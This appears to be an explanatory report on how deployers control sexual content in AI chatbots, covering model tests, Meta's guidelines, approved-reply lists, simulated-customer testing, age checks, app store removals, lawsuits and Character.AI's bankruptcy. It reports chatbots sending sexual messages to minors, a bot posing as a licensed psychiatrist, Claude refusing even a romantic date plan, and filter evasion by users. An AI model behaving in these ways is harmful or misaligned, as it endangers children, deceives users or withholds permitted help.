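Providers have trained their models to respond very differently to romantic requests. In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) gave four models the same 20 role-play requests in April and May 2025, with five at each of four levels, from a romantic evening to graphic sex. Lai scored the replies from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (direct or strongly implied sexual activity).

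- Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including a request to plan a romantic date.
- GPT-4o joined in the romantic scenes and steered more explicit requests towards milder ones.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash joined in at the two lower levels, gave mixed results at the third and refused all five of the most graphic requests.
- DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was inconsistent. Some of its replies promised to stay respectful and then became sexual.

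One mildly suggestive request from the second level scored 0 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o and 4 for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini wrote sexual text in reply to this mild request, although it refused the graphic ones. A model that refuses explicit requests may still write sexual replies to mild ones. This matters for a shop because a customer is more likely to open with something like "Can I take you home tonight?" than with a graphic request.

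GPT-4o often redirected the user by offering to write a tasteful romantic scene. That may satisfy the provider, but it is no use to a kitchenware shop like Copper & Thyme, which would have to specify where its character should steer the conversation instead.

Lai acknowledges that 20 requests are too few to generalize from. The models were tested without a shop's instructions, and newer ones have since replaced them. The paper's account of DeepSeek is also confused. It quotes two different replies to the same request, one as a flat refusal and the other as a broken promise. It also calls another reply explicit but scores it 1, the score for a polite refusal.

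### When the written rule is at fault

Training a model to follow a rule only helps if the rule is sound. *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) described an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Willison (2025), it ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to accept from the models when building and training them.

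Meta's document had a section on users who describe themselves as children. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that it prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Meta had therefore considered what its characters could say to children, but it drew the line in the wrong place. Its legal and policy teams and its chief ethicist were among those who approved the document, according to Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025).

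Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company said the passages conflicted with its broader policies and that it had removed them after Reuters raised concerns (Computing, *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*). In a letter to Meta, US senator Edward Markey objected that the company had not changed the rules until Reuters made them public.

The document is evidence of what Meta permitted, but not of how often its chatbots talked to children this way. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that the replies Meta's standards accepted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But a contractor who rated replies by these standards would have had no reason to reject a romantic reply to a child, and a test that checked the chatbot against them would have passed it.

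Copper & Thyme could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. It might approve a rule that allows "light flirting if the customer starts it" without considering that a customer could be 12. Before training or testing anything, the shop should write out the worst reply its rule would allow and show it to someone who did not help write the rule.

### Choosing from approved replies

Instead of letting the model write, the shop can give it 50 numbered replies and have it pick one. The software sets the probability of every other output to zero and rescales the rest:

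P(reply i | list) = P(reply i) / [P(reply 1) + … + P(reply 50)]

The software blocks everything except the 50 replies, so as long as it works, customers can see only sentences that the staff have approved. A list of forbidden words would still let euphemisms through.

Limiting the character to a list of replies controls which sentences it can say, but doesn't guarantee that they suit the question. Suppose a customer asks Juniper, "Can I take you home tonight?" The model gives a probability of 2% to the listed reply about collection and 1% to "I can only answer questions about our shop." The other 97% belongs to text that isn't on the list. After the software excludes that text and rescales the remaining probabilities, the reply about collection rises to 67%, and Juniper appears to accept the invitation.

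The shop could set a minimum probability, measured before rescaling, and send the general reply if no approved sentence reaches it. It could also remove "yes" from the approved sentences. The character could still answer the question about collection with "Orders placed before five are ready the same day", without agreeing to anything else.

Limiting a character to a list of answers takes away much of its freedom. If the list has a good answer to 90% of questions, a customer who asks six unrelated questions has only a 53% chance of getting a good answer to all of them. A shop might accept that and pass the remaining questions to staff, but a storytelling game can't easily do the same.

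In 2023, the Japanese game publisher Square Enix limited a detective game to prewritten replies. The game was a new version of *The Portopia Serial Murder Case*, then 40 years old, built to demonstrate software that interprets what players type. Square Enix gave it away as a "tech demonstration", although it contained the entire game (Anime News Network, 2023). An earlier version had used a language model to answer questions for which the game had no written reply. Square Enix removed that function because of a remaining risk of "unethical replies", according to the product text in Gematsu's *Square Enix AI Tech Preview*, and said it would consider restoring it once its research had made it safe.

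Square Enix didn't publish any of the replies or say how common they were, and by "unethical" it may not have meant sexual. Its caution is still understandable, because Vice noted that the language software appeared to run on the player's own computer. If so, the company could not have watched for bad replies as OpenAI did with AI Dungeon.

Players disliked the demonstration, and only 12% of its Steam reviews were positive at the time of Vice's report. The missing replies don't fully explain this. According to the demonstration's introduction, quoted by Digital Trends, players of early text games often knew what they wanted to do but "could not find the right wording". The new software was supposed to fix this, but it did not impress Digital Trends. A model that wrote fresh replies might have hidden the problem, but it would still have misunderstood the players.

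### Fixed scripts

A fixed script doesn't need a language model. The customer presses a button or types a word that the software recognises, and the software displays the line written for that input. If a customer types "Can I take you home tonight?", the software finds no match, so Juniper repeats the menu.

Having customers choose from buttons lets the shop control the order of the replies as well as their wording. With three buttons at each of four steps, there are 81 possible conversations, and one employee could read them all in a day. If the character instead picks from 50 approved replies over six turns, there are more than 15 billion possible sequences, too many for the shop to check even if it has approved every reply.

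However, Juniper can then respond only to what the writer foresaw. A customer whose pan has a loose handle may find no button for that problem, and a game character with a fixed script offers only conventional dialogue choices.

Scripts fail when their writers make mistakes or nobody reviews old lines, as happened at Woolworths with Olive's remarks about her mother. Scripts can also repeat whatever a customer enters. If the script begins "Thanks, [name]!" and a customer enters an obscene phrase as a name, Juniper will say it. The shop should leave out the name or check it first.

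A deployer can combine these limits. Copper & Thyme could let the model write about pans but answer romantic remarks with one fixed sentence. A separate program would have to recognise those remarks, and the model would answer any it missed.

### Testing with simulated customers

The shop can check a script by reading it, but it has to test a model that writes or selects replies. Staff can't type thousands of conversations, so the shop could have a second model play the customers. One customer might be in a hurry, another might be lonely and mildly flirtatious, and a third might persist after a polite refusal. Staff or another program then check the conversations for unsuitable replies.

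Simulated customers don't reliably stay in character either. In *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think*, Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong (2025) had Mistral-3.1-Small, which had done better than proprietary models in early trials, play customers shopping for a laptop. Each shopper had a personality, a way of speaking, some knowledge of computers, a starting mood and a list of preferences, including faults that would rule out a laptop. Of the 40 conversations, 65% contained a critical error, such as failing to mention an important preference or making a decision that contradicted it.

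Other models did most of the checking. Their judgments of whether a shopper had pursued its goals matched people's, scoring 0.9 out of 1, but their personality ratings correlated at only 0.53 with human ones. A test of Juniper would depend heavily on personality, because the shop needs to know whether the flirtatious customer actually flirted. The 65% comes from one model and one task, so other simulated customers could do better or worse.

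The shop's assistant, Juniper, can look safer than it is if the simulated customer doesn't stay in role. For example, the model playing a persistent flirt might become polite after two messages and make an ordinary purchase, so Juniper passes without having to handle persistent flirting. This may happen often with a model trained to refuse romantic role-play. The shop should therefore check the customer's side of each conversation and discard those in which the customer abandoned the role.

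### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the shop runs n independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a failure. The bound is 1% for a clean test of 300 conversations and 0.01% for one of 30,000. If Juniper has 5,000 conversations a month, a clean test of 3,000 is still compatible with five failures a month.

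Discarding conversations raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If simulated customers abandoned their roles in 65% of the 3,000 conversations, only 1,050 would count, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.29%. A checker that detects only 80% of failures raises the bound from 3/n to 3.75/n, where n is the number of conversations that count. Finding one failure raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

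The conversations also have to be independent. If the 3,000 come from 30 customer descriptions, each used 100 times, they contain much less information about customers unlike those 30. In the extreme case, each description either always or never causes a failure. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%, even if the descriptions are a random sample of Juniper's real customers.

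If the shop finds a failure and changes the instructions, it needs to test them on new conversations, because the fix may work only on those that revealed the problem. It also has to start counting failures again when the provider replaces the model, since an update can introduce a new fault, as DPD said had happened with its own system.

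## Adult modes, age checks and outside enforcement

A company has to decide what rule on sexual content its instructions, training and filters will enforce. This is easy for a toy or kitchenware shop, but harder for a companion app or general-purpose chatbot, because some adult customers want sexual role-play and other customers are children. OpenAI spent five months preparing an adult mode for ChatGPT before putting it on hold in March 2026. A provider, an app store, a regulator or a court may also press the company to change its rule.

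### The case for letting adults choose

OpenAI defended its plan on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults", according to AFP's report in the Malay Mail. An adult can lawfully buy or write an erotic novel, so on this view a company needs a good reason to refuse help with the same material.

The forum post *OpenAI's NSFW policy* (NSFW means "not safe for work") adds the practical point that people were already having sexual conversations with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings. One commenter added that nobody can stop people from running a DeepSeek model on their own computers. In the commenter's trials, the model complied in about 13 of 15 attempts when the prompt already contained an explicit scene.

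Earlier cases partly support the practical argument. Character.AI users exchanged advice on getting around its filters, and thousands of people joined a competitor's Discord server after AI Dungeon tightened its rules in 2021. Adults who want only what an adult mode allows would no longer have a reason to evade the filters, but the mode would not deter people who want content it still prohibits, such as sexual content involving minors.

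The forum post's author found models with no limits a poor experience, because people can easily go past their own boundaries and get hurt. The post proposes a menu where users pick a level of explicitness before they start, such as that of a romance novel. Users could also name things the model must never do, restrict sexual chats to certain days, cap the number of turns, or leave immediately with an exit button.

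A commenter doubted that people know their own preferences well enough to choose from a menu, and suggested showing them sample stories and checking their reactions. Any such setting also works only if the software enforces it. For example, Replika users who chose a brother as their companion still complained that it made sexual advances.

The author also considered having the character sometimes refuse, as a person might, but decided against it. If the character claimed not to be in the mood, the user might keep reloading the app or open more accounts until it agreed, and so practice ignoring a refusal.

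### Attachment, children and reputation

According to Metropolitaine's *OpenAI abandonne la version érotique de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's own advisory council warned that children could get into ChatGPT's adult mode too easily and that adults could become unhealthily dependent on it. It also argued that a chatbot able to keep up a flirtation is no longer just a tool, and that people may confuse an assistant with a companion. One member feared that OpenAI would create a seductive "suicide coach", which vulnerable users would trust because it seemed to understand them.

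AFP, citing the Financial Times, reports that some OpenAI employees also questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity, and that investors thought the risk to its reputation was large compared with what it might earn.

These objections need separate answers because a perfect age check would keep children out but would not stop adults from becoming attached. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were forming strong emotional attachments to it, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*. That is more than 1 user in 800, and ChatGPT had no adult mode at the time. Attachment therefore doesn't require erotica, but the estimate doesn't show whether erotica would make it more common.

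OpenAI gave this uncertainty as a reason for waiting, saying there was no "empirical evidence" yet and that it wanted long-term research on sexual conversations and attachment first. The company could gather some evidence in a trial by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of verified adult volunteers access to the adult mode and comparing the two halves after several months.

The investors' objection is stronger for a company that sells ChatGPT to schools and employers than for one that already advertises AI romance, because the first has much more to lose from a scandal about erotica.

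Luka, the maker of Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023. Harassment complaints then fell sharply, which suggests that the removal helped users who had never wanted advances, but other users pointed to ads that had promised sexual relationships. By stopping before the launch, OpenAI at least avoided taking away something that people had paid for or become attached to.

### OpenAI's adult mode, from announcement to suspension

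Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Inferse's *OpenAI Allows Mature Content on ChatGPT for Verified Adult Users Starting December* (2025) gives the planned start as December 2025. OpenAI later postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

At launch, the plan covered only sexual text, not sexual images, audio or video. Metropolitaine notes that this would have suited laws such as Britain's Online Safety Act, which it describes as mainly aimed at pornographic images.

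In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch again. A spokesperson, quoted in Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026), said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, including the model's intelligence and personality. The spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time". On March 26 OpenAI confirmed that the project was on hold indefinitely.

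OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, that week to concentrate on fewer products. The suspension is weak evidence that the company found adult modes too dangerous in principle, because it had other uses for its staff and computers as well as safety concerns.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for people aged 13 to 17 with tighter limits on sexual material, as The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков* reports. Its rules bar the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or hinting that it has feelings. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

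The teen version and the adult mode both depend on sorting users by age, so suspending the adult mode did not remove the need for a reliable age check.

### Declaring, predicting and proving an age

A service can ask users how old they are, estimate their age from how they behave, or demand proof.

**Declaration** costs almost nothing to run. The user enters a date of birth and the software accepts it without checking, so it stops only children who answer honestly. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, worked this way. *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (Singh, 2026) reports that Apple and Google both listed Talkie as suitable for people over 18, while the app itself turned away only those under 14 or 16, depending on the country. In some countries, a 14-year-old could register with their real date of birth, and a younger child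 only had to enter a false one.

OpenAI began using **age prediction** in January 2026. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from account information and behaviour, including when the person is active. If it classes an account as a minor's, OpenAI places extra limits on content such as sexual and romantic role-play.

OpenAI also gives the teen version to anyone who says they are under 18. It makes sense to believe this without proof because an adult who wants full access has no reason to say it, though a child has a reason to claim to be older.

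Age prediction is probably least reliable when the account has little history or several users. If a nine-year-old borrows a parent's tablet, the software has months of the parent's messages and a few minutes of the child's. The software may also mistake an adult for a teenager if they use ChatGPT mostly to help with homework after school.

**Proof** usually means a photograph of an identity document, which the service or an outside company may compare with a selfie. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would combine its own prediction models with outside tools, including one from the identity-checking company Persona. Unlike prediction, a passport gives a real date of birth, but a child may still use someone else's.

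An adult may also hesitate to show a passport to a company that stores sexual conversations. The AI Dungeon leak exposed stories, and a leak that matched them to legal names would be much worse. An outside age-checking service can reduce this risk by telling the app only that the person is over 18 and then deleting the document.

### What an error rate above 10% means

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's age check had an error rate of more than 10%. Lui's *Open AI enterre son projet de conversations érotiques avec l'IA* repeats the figure but does not specify whether the software classed minors as adults or adults as minors. Only the first error would let children into an adult mode.

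Metropolitaine cites a more specific figure from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system wrongly classed teenagers as adults in 12% of cases. The Financial Times figure probably refers to the same error, since Lui connects it with fears about exposing minors. In August 2026, 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* quoted experts who said that OpenAI had published neither its false-positive nor its false-negative rate.

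If 100,000 minors use a service and the software classifies 10% of them as adults, 10,000 can enter the adult mode. At 12%, 12,000 can.

The company could lower the number by moving the threshold, but adults would be worse off. Suppose the service also has 900,000 adult users. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors | Minors' share of adult-mode accounts |
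|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20,000 (20%) | 18,000 (2%) | 2.2% |
| Middle | 10,000 (10%) | 72,000 (8%) | 1.2% |
| Strict | 2,000 (2%) | 270,000 (30%) | 0.3% |

With the middle threshold, the company could truthfully say that almost 99% of accounts with adult access belong to adults, even though a tenth of the minors on its service also have access. To evaluate such a claim, readers also need to know what share of minors the system misses.

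Adults wrongly classed as minors need a way to appeal, normally through a document check. The strict threshold would send 270,000 adults to that check, and many would refuse or leave.

Some of the 10,000 minors are more worrying than others. The software probably misses mostly older teenagers, who are harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are. Many of the 10,000 would also never start a sexual conversation. If 20,000 of the 100,000 minors try to start one, and the software misses 10% of them, 2,000 get in.

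If the adult mode also required a document, and that check wrongly accepted 5% of minors, the number of minors who got through would fall from 2,000 to 100. This assumes the two checks fail independently. A teenager who uses an older brother's account and also has his driving licence could pass both.

Repeating the prediction can make things better or worse. If the software reassesses every account each month and always misses the same teenagers, the total stays at 10,000. But if it misses a fresh 10% each time, the share of minors who have had adult access at some point within three months is

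1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

or about 27,000 of the 100,000. A company could limit this by withholding adult access until an account had passed several assessments in a row.

### When a provider or app store acts

The model provider can often force a change fastest, because a deployer's character stops working without a model. OpenAI did not have to prove a case in court when it told Latitude to filter AI Dungeon in 2021, or when it suspended the maker of the Kumma bear a day after a critical report.

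If a company runs its own model, no provider can shut it down by closing an account. Character.AI, for example, once developed its own models and later switched to training open-weight ones further, which their makers publish for anyone to run.

An app store can act against a company by refusing to distribute its app. In November 2026 Apple removed MiniMax's Talkie from its App Store worldwide, after an investigation by ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the app's characters had sent children sexually inappropriate and abusive messages. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) adds that company documents showed MiniMax had designed the app to deepen users' emotional bonds.

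Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store after an investigation by journalists, citing sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). Apple acted under its own rules, and no court had examined the journalists' evidence.

The date of the app's removal is uncertain. AppleInsider puts it on Wednesday, apparently November 25, the day the investigation appeared. According to a tracking service Faisal cites, the app disappeared between November 17 and 18 from all 51 national stores that carried it. The earlier date fits his account that Apple acted after the reporters had shown it their findings.

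The removal stopped new iPhone downloads but did not change how the characters behaved. Copies already on people's phones kept working, so a child who had installed the app could go on receiving the same messages. Talkie also remained available on Google Play and on the web. It had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website in October.

The pressure on MiniMax to satisfy Apple is mainly financial, since Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of the company's income in 2024.

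Apple prohibits "overtly sexual or pornographic material" but doesn't seem to have applied its rules consistently. In July 2025 xAI added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok app. The Mac Observer's *Why Is a Sexually Explicit Chatbot Available to Kids* reports that Ani became sexually explicit after a few interactions, and that the app kept its rating for ages 12 and up. Ani's system prompt instructed the model to take the initiative most of the time, which makes it hard for xAI to blame users for starting these conversations.

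Apple removed Talkie but not Grok, although Talkie had the stricter age rating. Apple may have had stronger evidence against Talkie, because the reporters had accounts from parents of children who received the messages. A deployer still can't safely assume its app is acceptable just because a similar one remains on sale.

A company that owns popular characters can force a narrower change. Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025 over chatbots based on its characters, and Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI said it had removed them. The letter relied on copyright, so it didn't protect children talking to characters Disney didn't own.

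### What regulators asked for

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Character.AI and six other technology companies to explain in detail how they protect minors from harm by AI. The orders did not require any product changes, and they were not a finding that any of the companies had broken the law.

The next month Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually lower. They could still make videos and stories with its characters. Ending open-ended chat is a stronger control than a filter because it removes the open text box in which a conversation can drift, but it works only for teenagers whom the age check identifies.

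The company said it made the decision because of reports and feedback from "regulators, safety experts, and parents". The FTC's orders may have contributed, but several families were already suing, and US senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before the announcement. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose products for minors solicit or produce sexual content.

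Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that the service "exposes minors to sexual conduct and/or exploitation" and encourages suicide and self-injury. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. The states would have to prove these allegations.

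### Suing over the design

The best-known private lawsuit came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, arguing that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused her son's death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

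Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the claims in the complaint are true, without deciding whether they are, and considers whether the law would then allow the lawsuit to continue. In May 2025 the court let it continue. Butler's *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* explains the ruling.

The company's first difficulty was product liability law, which makes manufacturers responsible for defective goods. Courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products. If they did, a novel's publisher might be liable for what a reader did after finishing it. The judge accepted that principle but held that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. Garcia could therefore sue over the app's design, even though the harm to her son came through conversations.

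Character.AI also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court agreed that the company could argue on behalf of its users, who may have a right to receive information. It declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The ruling matters to other deployers, who could argue that they shouldn't have to answer for replies that nobody at the company wrote or saw. Under the court's reasoning, a plaintiff can point to choices the company did make, such as leaving out guardrails. But this was one trial court's view of untested allegations, and other courts don't have to follow it.

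Another lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024 concerned sexual output more directly. The Decoder's *New lawsuit claims Google-backed Character.AI chatbots harmed "thousands of kids"* reports its allegation that a nine-year-old girl had "hypersexualized interactions" with the service. The plaintiffs argued that Character.AI could have programmed its chatbots not to harm children. The company pointed to measures that reduced suggestive content for teenagers, and Google said Character.AI was a separate business.

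In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. A settlement can bring families money and spare them a trial, but it doesn't decide who was at fault or give other companies a ruling to follow.

In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, a parent suing Character.AI objected that the company was trying to keep the family's lawsuit out of public view. The parent called for neutral third parties to safety-test and certify AI products before release, and for companies to face the same kind of liability as makers of unsafe consumer goods.

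Juries have reached verdicts on children's safety in other online services. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that did not concern AI characters. The case was about whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms and failed to protect children from sexual exploitation.

### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or looks for a buyer.

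Character.AI partly blamed its legal troubles for its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company named its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its legal costs as enormous, and that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

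The figures support this. Bot Mutiny relays them from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Each 2026 average is the January to August total divided by eight.

| Item | Million dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | 2.5 |
| Highest subscription revenue | 2.8 |
| Highest revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
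| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In 2026 the company spent more on computing each month than it earned in its best month. Computing and salaries together cost $9.5 million a month, so it was losing at least $4.2 million a month before legal costs.

Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that revenue peaked in August. If the company earned $5.3 million that month and lost $8 million to $9 million, it must have spent about $14 million. Computing and salaries, at their average for the year, account for $9.5 million of that. The remaining $4 million to $5 million would cover legal bills and all other expenses. On this rough estimate, legal bills made up at most about half the loss.

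Lawsuits can also harm a company beyond the legal bills. Investors may avoid a company that could lose a large case. Adams wrote that many employees left because they doubted the company's long-term future. The ban on open-ended chat for minors may also have reduced revenue. These effects are hard to measure, and the company had never been profitable, so it would be wrong to say the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

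Companion chatbots are expensive to run partly because they encourage long chats, in which each reply costs more than the last. Character.AI cut its computing bill by moving to cheaper processors and open-weight models.

### What happens to the lawsuits and the chat logs

Character.AI hoped to use the bankruptcy to settle all the claims against it together, including private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to use some of Character.AI's technology, and other companies could bid more. CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that Character.AI expected to complete the sale by late November or early December and that it would close the platform if nobody wanted to keep running it.

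The sale gave the states another way to demand changes. On October 14 a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the business or its data must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny. They reserved the right to object to a deal that did not address these issues. A demand like this could bind a new owner before it takes over, which a lawsuit against the old company may not do.

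Character.AI's privacy policy gives the states a practical reason to worry about privacy. As CBS News describes it, the policy allows the company to disclose chat transcripts, voice recordings and images in a sale or while negotiating one. Some of those transcripts contain romantic and sexual conversations, and until November 2025 the people writing them could be as young as 13. In October, the company reminded users that they could delete their accounts.
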